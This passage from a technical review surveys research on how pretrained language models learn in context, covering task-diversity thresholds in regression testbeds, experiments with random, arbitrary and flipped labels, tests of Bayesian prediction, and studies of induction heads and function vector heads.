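*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, compared language models with several algorithms at once. The team used sequences from known hidden Markov models (chains of unseen states that produce visible symbols), so they could calculate the best possible predictions.

They tested 12 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on 75 such processes, each with four hidden states and an alphabet of two, four or eight symbols. The sequences were about 4,100 symbols long. The models received no further training. The main rivals were:

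| Method | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Linear n-gram | Adds up scores from each of the last n symbols, with weights fitted by online gradient descent or ridge regression |
| Non-linear n-gram | Learns a separate estimate for each combination of the last n symbols |
| Spectral | Tracks the hidden state using counts of single symbols, pairs and triples |
| Baum–Welch | Repeatedly re-estimates the whole hidden Markov model |

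With four symbols and n = 4, the linear version has 64 weights, while the non-linear version needs 1,024.

Most of the language models approached the best possible predictions as the sequences got longer. No single method matched the models on every process and at every length. Dai, Gao and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it predicted well from very short sequences, whereas the language models improved gradually. Linear n-grams fitted by ridge regression, or by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss, improved much as the language models did. Those fitted by gradient descent on squared error, the closest of these methods to von Oswald and colleagues' construction, were less accurate.

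When a process produced the same symbol every time, most of the language models also failed to keep predicting it, an error that none of these methods explains. The researchers attribute this to pretraining on natural language and left the case out of their later analysis.

To find out what a model computes internally, they trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to recover the quantities that each method would use. They then altered the model's internal state to match what a method would hold after a different sequence, and checked whether its prediction changed accordingly. This second step was essential because the model did not always use the information that the probes recovered. In two contrasting kinds of process, the probes easily recovered the bigram prediction, which uses only the latest symbol. Altering this information had almost no effect when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols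 were noisy, so the model was not relying on it there. The same alteration strongly changed the model's predictions when the latest symbol nearly identified the hidden state.

The n-gram methods fitted best overall. In the kind of process with slow changes and noisy symbols, altering the information for a linear n-gram over the last four symbols had a much larger effect than altering the information for the bigram or spectral method. The model's predictions converged to the linear n-gram's by the 64th symbol, while those of the other two methods still did not match the model's after 4,096. In the other kind of process, altering the information for any of the three methods had a strong effect.

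A small one-layer transformer trained from scratch on a single hidden Markov process gave a partly similar result. It attended mostly to about the last six symbols, and its output weights closely matched those of a linear predictor over recent symbols. But it could store the process's probabilities in its weights, whereas the pretrained models had to infer them from the prompt.

Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations that depend on a limited number of recent symbols and resemble gradient descent. Their evidence for the dependence on recent symbols is stronger than their evidence for the resemblance to gradient descent. In the main internal tests, they computed the n-gram weights with ridge regression, so the tests show that Qwen3-1.7B uses something like an n-gram prediction, but not how it learns the weights. The processes also had only a few symbols, and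 a model may use other methods on natural text.

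## Whether pretrained models recognise a known task or learn a new one

A model can answer a few-shot prompt correctly in two ways. It can use the demonstrations to recognise a task from its training and answer from what it already knows, or it can learn from them a rule that was not in its training data. In a regression testbed, researchers can tell the two apart quite precisely because they know every task the model trained on. With language models, they mostly have to change the labels in the prompt and see how the answers change.

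### Choosing from a list or fitting a new line

Garg and colleagues used a new weight vector for every training problem. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead trained transformers on noisy regression problems that used only a fixed list of M weight vectors, each with eight numbers. They then tested the transformers on problems with new vectors.

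Two reference predictors show what the transformer might be doing. The best predictor for the training tasks is a Bayesian average over the list, in which a vector counts for more the better it fits the demonstrations:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of vector wᵢ on the demonstrations and σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression with a penalty of σ² allows for every possible vector and is the best predictor for new tasks.

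Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 4, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), which come from a new slope of 2. The total squared error is 5 for slope 1 and 20 for slope 4, so the Bayesian average puts practically all its weight on slope 1 and predicts 3 at x = 3. Ridge regression gives a slope of 10/5.25, or about 1.90, and predicts 5.7. More demonstrations from the new line would bring the ridge slope closer to 2 but would only increase the Bayesian average's weight on slope 1.

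With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian average, doing as well as possible on those vectors and poorly on new ones. As the number of training vectors grew, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, until it solved new problems about as well as ridge regression did.

Raventós and colleagues locate a threshold in the number of vectors by testing how extra training changes the model. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ vectors (1,024 to 16,384), more training sequences per vector made the model less like ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, they made it more like ridge regression, even though the Bayesian average would have given a lower training loss. A model below the threshold can still do fairly well on new problems, so the threshold is consistent with Garg and colleagues' good results from 10,000 vectors.

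One possible explanation is that the transformer uses the list but stores the vectors imprecisely. To test this, the researchers replaced each vector in the Bayesian average with a cloud of nearby vectors. The transformer still did better than this modified average, even with the cloud size that worked best on new tasks.

The threshold depends on the data, the model's size and the training settings. It rose from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ when the vectors grew from 8 to 32 numbers. A smaller model had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and stronger weight decay (a training penalty that keeps weights small) lowered it.

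### Fit against complexity

It is odd that training should favour a predictor that does worse on the training data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. They call the average over known tasks the memorising predictor and the one that allows for all tasks the generalising predictor. They model the trained transformer's output as a mixture of the two, with these log odds in favour of memorising:

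γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each one by compressing the predictor's code and data and taking the size of the smallest file. A longer list of vectors makes the memorising predictor's file larger, while the generalising predictor needs only a formula. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor. As N grows, the memorising predictor's better fit counts for more, though with diminishing returns. If α were 0.5 (an invented value), four times as much training would double the first term.

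The other three constants, α, β and γ, must be fitted to the transformer's predictions. With values fitted to checkpoints from 11 training runs, the formula also predicted the transformer's outputs in conditions left out of the fit. The average R² was 0.97 across many regression setups. The formula worked about as well for two other tasks, labelling items and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn.

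Raventós and colleagues concluded that models trained on many tasks only become more like the generalising predictor, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that such models moved slowly towards memorising in the urn task. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold depends partly on when training stops, although the switch to memorising may take too long to observe. They tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, so how well it predicts answers to new tasks is still unknown.

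### Changing the labels

The researchers who introduced GINC had proposed that language models, too, use demonstrations to locate a concept learned in pretraining. Nobody can write down the two reference predictors for a language model, but recognition and learning should respond differently to changed labels. The last two columns show what each would do if it worked alone:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label given to "A joy to watch" | Recognition alone | Learning alone |
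|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | Right answers | Right answers |
| Random | positive or negative, by chance | Right answers | About chance |
| Arbitrary | foo | About chance | Right answers in the new labels |
| Flipped | negative | The original labels | The flipped labels |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, 16 demonstrations with random labels. For nearly all the models, scores were at most 5 points lower than with correct labels. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in several model set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted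 labels directly from inputs. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on prompts made of demonstrations, had the smallest drop, 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suggest that this training taught the model to ignore how inputs and labels were paired. In a regression testbed, training with an in-context objective has the opposite effect. This is probably because a film review and the word "positive" already reveal the task, whereas the inputs in a regression prompt are random numbers that reveal nothing about w, so the model has to use the pairing.

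### Recognition and learning at different sizes

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition and arbitrary labels to measure task learning. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. In the arbitrary condition, they removed all instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, assigned to the classes at random for each prompt.

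Accuracy with random labels was above chance even for the smallest models and hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations, while accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

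Neither measure fully separates recognition from learning. Random labels mislead a model that learns from them, so a flat curve could hide better recognition in large models. Arbitrary labels require little learning. A model that already distinguishes favourable from unfavourable reviews only has to find out which symbol stands for which. With two labels, it is choosing between two known options, much like the Bayesian average with its two slopes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

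Flipped labels are a harder test because the demonstrations contradict what the model already knows. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that was right 90% of the time with correct demonstrations should fall to 10% if it follows the flipped ones perfectly. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and the largest versions of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models lost some accuracy but often stayed at or above chance.

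Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning to follow instructions also had an effect. The fine-tuned versions of PaLM never fell clearly below chance, even with every label flipped, but they did better than ordinary PaLM when the labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". The largest models could also classify points by a linear rule with arbitrary labels. This task is closer to a regression testbed than sorting reviews is, because it has no familiar category for the model to recognise.

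### Labels matter more than accuracy suggests

Accuracy can hide a large change in a model's predictions. If random labels reduce the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60%, the model still gets the question right. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore also measured probabilities in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations that would fit in the context window. For the largest LLaMA 2 model, random labels reduced the probability of the right answer on all nine datasets. On film reviews, the right answer was typically about 1.7 times as probable after correctly labelled demonstrations as after randomly labelled ones.

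They give several reasons why Min and colleagues found so little effect from random labels. The study mostly used 16 demonstrations, but random labels do more harm in longer prompts. Only one of the models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly. Some of the models may also have been close to guessing already, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels clearly reduced performance on almost every dataset when the demonstrations resembled the query.

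Kossen and colleagues also made a task that could not have been in any training data, using private messages between two of the paper's authors and asking the models who had written each one. Every model except one small Falcon model did better than guessing. This is the best evidence here that language models can learn a new relation between inputs and labels, because no model could have known these two people's writing habits. Telling authors apart is a familiar kind of problem, though, so the models may have needed to learn only a few differences in style.

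In the flipped-label test, Kossen and colleagues found that even models with 7 billion parameters could learn the new labels to some extent, contrary to Wei and colleagues. But the models stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap stopped shrinking as the prompt got longer. Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. The evidence for this is limited because the 2023 models they tested restricted how long the prompts could be.

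### Flipped labels in newer models

Later results on small models differ. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot learn flipped labels. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. It no longer favoured the original labels, but it did not consistently use the flipped ones either, which would have given a score near zero.

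By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested learned flipped labels, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. These two use a different mechanism in place of some or all attention layers, so the result does not show whether transformers of that size can learn flipped labels.

Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts. Krishna Kumar used at most eight demonstrations, a quarter as many as Wei and colleagues used on two-label tasks, and began each prompt with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which contradicts the flipped examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models a language model's answers to several kinds of prompt, including financial news with switched sentiment labels, as Bayesian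 updating. In its formula, the odds of following the demonstrations grow with the number of examples in the same way that Wurgaft and colleagues' odds of memorising grow with training. The answers change slowly at first, then quickly, so a test with eight demonstrations may end before the switch is complete.

Recognising a known task and learning a new one may also interfere with each other during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete, and that stronger competition is correlated with worse in-context learning.

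### Misleading context in small and pretrained models

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, ran a small-scale counterpart of the flipped-label test. They trained models with 0.3 to 7.5 million weights on four artificial tasks: operations on bits, operations on strings, arithmetic modulo 10 and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Each task had a fixed rule, which a model could either store in its weights or infer from the demonstrations. At test time, the demonstrations followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one, such as leaving a bit unchanged when the task was to flip it.

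On bits and strings, wrong demonstrations misled models more when they had been trained with more demonstrations per prompt, and accuracy on these prompts fell towards chance. On modular arithmetic, the number of demonstrations made no difference, and on the cipher it had only a small effect at the longest prompts. The same kind of model can therefore rely on its weights for one task and on the prompt for another. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models come to depend on demonstrations when these make the task easier to learn. They support this with the finding that extra demonstrations reduced the average size of the training gradients only on bits and strings.

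Their experiments on pretrained models gave similar results, but the misleading context was documents supporting a wrong answer rather than examples of a wrong rule. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. When more of these documents came from the same field as the question, the models later did better with documents supporting the right answer, but worse with documents supporting a wrong answer or with no documents. The study shows that training can make both small and pretrained models depend more on their context, but they did not test whether pretrained models respond to misleading demonstrations as the small ones did.

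### Tests of Bayesian prediction

If language models treat demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task, their predictions should obey the rules of probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one consequence, the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, as with coin flips or patients in a drug trial, a model's prediction for the next observation must equal its average prediction after it has generated more observations itself, because those observations contain no new information.

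Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times out of ten, and all biases were equally likely beforehand. The probability of heads on the next flip is then (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 2/3. If the model generates that flip, it gets heads with probability 2/3, which raises its estimate to 9/13, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers its estimate to 8/13. The average of the new estimates, weighted by these probabilities, is 2/3 · 9/13 + 1/3 · 8/13, which equals the original 2/3. A model whose estimates drift towards 50% as it generates more flips violates the property.

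Falck and colleagues gave models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of observations and had them generate more. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor for another 25 flips, though GPT-4 often did not. Models left that range more often when they generated 100 flips. Given numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

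This rules out exact Bayesian prediction on such data, but a model can fail the test and still predict well. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much the violations reduce accuracy. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits higher than the ideal Bayesian predictor's, so it typically gave the next flip a probability about 1.4% lower, in relative terms, than the ideal predictor did. (Before scoring, they mixed in a 1% share of equal probabilities to avoid extreme losses.) On regression with one input and 100 examples, the model's expected next digit had a correlation of 0.988 with the Bayesian one, but the gap in loss was larger, at 0.131 bits.

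Many sensible methods agree after 256 flips, so the small gap at that point is weak evidence for any one of them. Short sequences are more informative. A method that uses only observed frequencies gives zero probability to any symbol it has not yet seen. Qwen's predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to that method's, especially when there were few examples.

Neither result shows whether a language model recognises tasks or learns them. Raventós and colleagues' two reference predictors are both Bayesian. One starts from a short list of tasks and the other from all possible tasks, and both would pass the martingale test. The title of their paper calls the second predictor's behaviour "non-Bayesian" only because it does not match the list of training tasks. Passing the test would not prove that a model is Bayesian. A rule that moves its estimate of the probability of heads a tenth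 of the way towards 1 after heads and towards 0 after tails also passes, although it gives more weight to recent coin flips. Kossen and colleagues found that language models also favour recent evidence. After equal numbers of demonstrations with ordinary and flipped labels, the models favoured whichever kind came last.

### Counting tasks in a text corpus

In the regression testbed, a task is one weight vector, and the researcher chooses how many there are. Text isn't divided into tasks this way. Judging film reviews and judging hotel reviews could be one task or two, and a single paragraph may involve translation, arithmetic and recalling a fact. A corpus could contain a handful of tasks or billions, depending on how finely one divides them. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to sort a text corpus into tasks and measure their diversity.

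The threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks therefore cannot be applied to a language model. Even with an agreed way of counting tasks, the threshold would be different, because in the testbed it changed with the size of the problem, the model and the weight decay. It is also unclear which tasks would count as new, since that depends on which tasks the training text contained. Kossen and colleagues' private messages avoid this problem only for the particular link between messages and authors.

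Researchers can still test whether greater task diversity has the same effect in language pretraining. They could add a family of tasks they can count to ordinary text, such as ciphers with different keys, and vary the number of keys while keeping the total amount of cipher text fixed. If the regression result transfers, models trained on few keys should decode only text that uses those keys, while models trained on many should also decode text that uses new ones.

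## Induction heads and function vector heads

Changing the labels in a prompt shows how a language model uses its demonstrations, but not which of its components are responsible for this. Most research on those components concerns two types of attention head, induction heads and function vector heads. Researchers first found induction heads in two-layer transformers small enough to analyse weight by weight, then proposed that these heads also drive in-context learning in large models. Function vector heads are a rival explanation, which researchers developed by studying large models directly.

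### A circuit of two heads

An induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", each word is one token, and the model has to predict what comes next:

| Position | Token | Preceding token, stored by the earlier head | Same as the current token, "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | no |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | yes |
| 3 | met | Dursley | no |
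| 4 | Mrs | met | no |

At each position, the earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends to the token before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. At the last position, the induction head compares the current token with the stored previous tokens. The only match is at position 2, so the head attends there and copies that position's token, which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

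The circuit compares tokens and doesn't depend on which ones usually go together, so it works even on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated random sequence. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In copying, it makes that token more probable as the next token. The circuit also causes predictable errors when a repeated token is followed by something new. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" once they had induction heads.

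A standard one-layer transformer cannot build this circuit, because the induction head needs tokens that a head in an earlier layer has stored. GPT-2 seems to have a different version, in which an earlier head finds the first "Mrs" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Two models can therefore show the same behaviour while using partly different steps.

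### Causal and correlational evidence

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models, from one-layer transformers to a model with 13 billion weights. All were trained on text, so going from the small models to the large ones changes the size and architecture but not the basic objective. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference and rated their evidence separately for each group:

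| Evidence | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and the token-loss difference appear together | Correlational | Correlational | Correlational |
| Making induction easier changes when in-context learning appears | Interventional | Interventional | Interventional, but weak |
| Ablating induction heads reduces the token-loss difference | Causal, strong | Causal, but unclear whether they account for most of it | Not tested |
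| Individual heads also match abstract patterns | | | Examples only |

To make induction easier, they changed the keys, the vectors that an attention head compares with the current position. Each key became a mixture of the ordinary key kⱼ and the previous position's key:

s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. A head can then find "Dursley" by its preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed the large token-loss difference that they normally lack, and deeper models developed it earlier.

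Induction heads seemed to account for nearly all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models. In models with MLPs, removing a head also disrupts whatever the MLPs compute from its output, so it is harder to attribute the damage to the head alone.

For large models, the argument rests mainly on timing, since induction heads form just as the token-loss difference rises. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, which is that models may first learn to combine heads from different layers at this point in training. That would let many other circuits form at the same time.

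They also looked at individual induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the next word's counterpart in the earlier versions. They examined another head on a small classification task in which, for example, a month and an animal had the label 0 and a month and a fruit had the label 1. When the model had to predict a label, about 65% of this head's attention went to earlier examples of the right category, although only about a quarter of the examples belonged to it. Both heads also copied random sequences. These cases make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but without ablations they do not show that the model needed these heads for the tasks.

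### Moving a task from one prompt to another

A prompt like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" should continue with "Yellow", which literal copying cannot produce because the word does not appear in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the model instead compresses the demonstrations into one vector that represents the task, then applies the task to the query.

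They tested the idea in three steps:

1. Give the model the demonstrations with an unrelated query, such as "Plum →", and record its internal state at the final arrow after a certain layer.
2. Give it only "Corn →", with no demonstrations.
3. Replace the state at the arrow with the recorded one, at the same layer, and let the remaining layers finish.

The unrelated query keeps information about corn out of the vector, and removing the demonstrations prevents the later layers from using them. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. Without the inserted vector, the models reached 10–20%.

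Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector that conflicted with the demonstrations. The demonstrations mapped each letter to the next one in the alphabet, while the vector came from a prompt about capitalising letters. The model capitalised the query 77% of the time. It had therefore largely identified the task by the layer where they inserted the vector, and relied little on the demonstrations after that.

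In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced such a code to particular attention heads. They used activation patching on prompts with shuffled answers to find the heads that did most to restore the right answer. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on correct prompts for that task. They used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

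They then added the vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks, counting only queries that the model could answer after ten correct demonstrations:

| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled answers | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
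| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The function vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word "usually means", it gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

When the model is about to answer, function vector heads attend mainly to the outputs in the demonstrations. Todd and colleagues note that induction heads behave similarly, although not all function vector heads show the same pattern on other repeated text. It was therefore unclear whether the two types were different heads or the same ones.

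### Comparing the two types of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two types in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. To calculate a head's induction score, they fed each model 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same tokens again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. The score is

(1/50) · Σᵢ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where A is the share of attention that the head gives to the token after the first copy. A perfect induction head would score 1.

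The function vector score follows Todd and colleagues' method. If p̃ is a prompt with shuffled answers, y is the correct answer, and ā is the head's average output on correct prompts for the task, the score is

P(y | p̃, head output = ā) − P(y | p̃)

averaged over prompts and tasks. If inserting the average output raised the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 25% (invented figures), the score would be 0.15.

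Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score in 12 models. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Function vector heads were usually in slightly later layers. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function vector scores.

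This correlation matters for ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by score alone, removing either type reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, with function vector heads causing the larger drop. They then repeated the test "with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they kept the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In each case they removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads:

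| Heads removed, with exclusion | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | In models above 1 billion weights, about the same effect as removing random heads | The larger effect in models above 345 million weights |
| Function vector heads | Large drop | The smaller effect in the same models |

In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads and function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. As models grew, the gap between these effects widened, while the gap between the heads' effects on the token-loss difference narrowed. Induction heads therefore look most important for few-shot learning in the smallest models, and most detailed studies of induction heads had used small models.

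Yin and Steinhardt's design somewhat favours function vector heads, because their score measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score comes from attention to random tokens. They used different tasks for scoring and evaluation, but a head that helps with some few-shot tasks is likely to help with others. The more informative result is that removing many induction heads from large models reduced few-shot accuracy only slightly.

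However, ablating a group of heads can have little overall effect even when its members influence the answer, because they may have large effects in opposite directions. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) divides candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppress it. On one task in Pythia-410M, removing the writers reduced the correct label's advantage by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, but removing both groups changed almost nothing. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

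### Heads that change roles

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and kept getting stronger. Many of the eventual function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

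They suggest two explanations. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function vector mechanism, although this does not account for function vector heads whose induction scores were always low. Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. If so, heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy.

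Şahin and colleagues provide evidence against a strong version of the first explanation. In the model they trained without a reward for copying, only one head had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. That model still developed function vector heads, which were important for tasks whose answers it could not copy. Some weak prefix matching remained, so induction could still help function vector heads form, but they do not seem to need many strong induction heads first.

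### Why another study found induction heads essential

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached the opposite conclusion with Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compared this with ablating random heads in the same layers. In one set of tasks, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they followed a pattern and "Bar" if they were random. These are Llama's scores after ten demonstrations, where guessing gives 50%:

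| Pattern | All heads | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Induction attention blocked in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X H X H | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 65.3% |
| V D D D | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 68.7% |
| X B V B X | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 56.5% |

These heads make up 1% of Llama's total, or only about ten. Removing them also reduced the benefit of demonstrations on most of the ordinary language tasks. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing these heads shrank the gain from ten demonstrations by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% when random heads were removed.

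The choice of measure explains why Yin and Steinhardt disagree with Olsson and colleagues, who used the token-loss difference. Şahin and colleagues found that this measure mostly reflects copying. When they calculated it only on tokens that induction could not predict, their ordinary model and the one trained without a reward for copying no longer differed significantly. But Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, as Yin and Steinhardt did, so something else must explain why they disagree.

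Overlap between induction heads and function vector heads is the most likely reason that Crosbie and Shutova's results differ from Yin and Steinhardt's. Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by prefix matching alone, and some of those heads may also have been function vector heads. Their results resemble what Yin and Steinhardt found before they excluded overlapping heads.

Crosbie and Shutova's last test, shown in the final column, does not answer this objection, because it cannot distinguish induction heads from function vector heads. They left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. At the final colon of a prompt, these tokens are the labels of the demonstrations, which function vector heads also attend to.

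The tasks may also matter. "Foo" and "Bar" both appear in the demonstrations, so the model can answer by copying. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of their 45 tasks as requiring the model to produce an answer rather than extract it from the prompt. Şahin and colleagues show that copying can help even on such tasks, because different queries sometimes have the same answer. When they removed every demonstration that shared the query's answer, the ordinary model's average accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points, while the average accuracy of the model trained without a reward for copying rose by 2.6 points. Induction heads may therefore contribute more when the right label is already in the prompt. The size of this contribution is uncertain because Crosbie and Shutova did not repeat their ablations with function vector heads excluded.

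### Copying tokens and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. To tell them apart, the researchers took a head's output from just before a repeated word, inserted it into a prompt without the earlier copy, and measured whether it made the word's second token more probable. The word "waxwing", for example, may be split into the tokens `w`, `ax` and `wing`. A head that copies only the next token would make `w` more probable, but not `ax`.

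In four models with about 7 to 8 billion weights, few heads ranked highly on both kinds of copying. The two types also attended to different places, with token heads attending to the next token and concept heads to the end of the next word. Ablation in Llama 2 7B separated their roles:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
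| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate words or give synonyms | Little effect | Large drop |

The results for token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama-3-8B and asked it to copy a short Python loop, it instead wrote a one-line expression with the same meaning.

Function vector heads have a third role. Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt and inserted them into a Japanese–Chinese one. Llama 2 7B then often gave the word from the first prompt, but in Chinese. Inserting the function vector heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another changed the language of the answer but kept the word. It therefore seems that, in translation, concept heads carry what to say and function vector heads carry which task to perform. The division is not perfect,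 since the strongest concept head in both Llama models was also the strongest function vector head.

### What holds beyond small models

Literal copying is the part of the small-model account that transfers best. Heads with high prefix-matching scores occur in pretrained models of every size tested, from 70 million to 20 billion parameters, and ablating them makes models worse at repeating random tokens and at predicting text later in a document. The claim that these heads drive most in-context learning does not hold for few-shot accuracy in large models.

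*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) confirmed this split, using exclusion, in three new models of about 3 billion weights. They were an ordinary transformer, a model grown during training by duplicating its layers, and a looped model that applied a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. But removing larger shares of induction heads lowered few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction thus depends on its architecture and training as well as its size.

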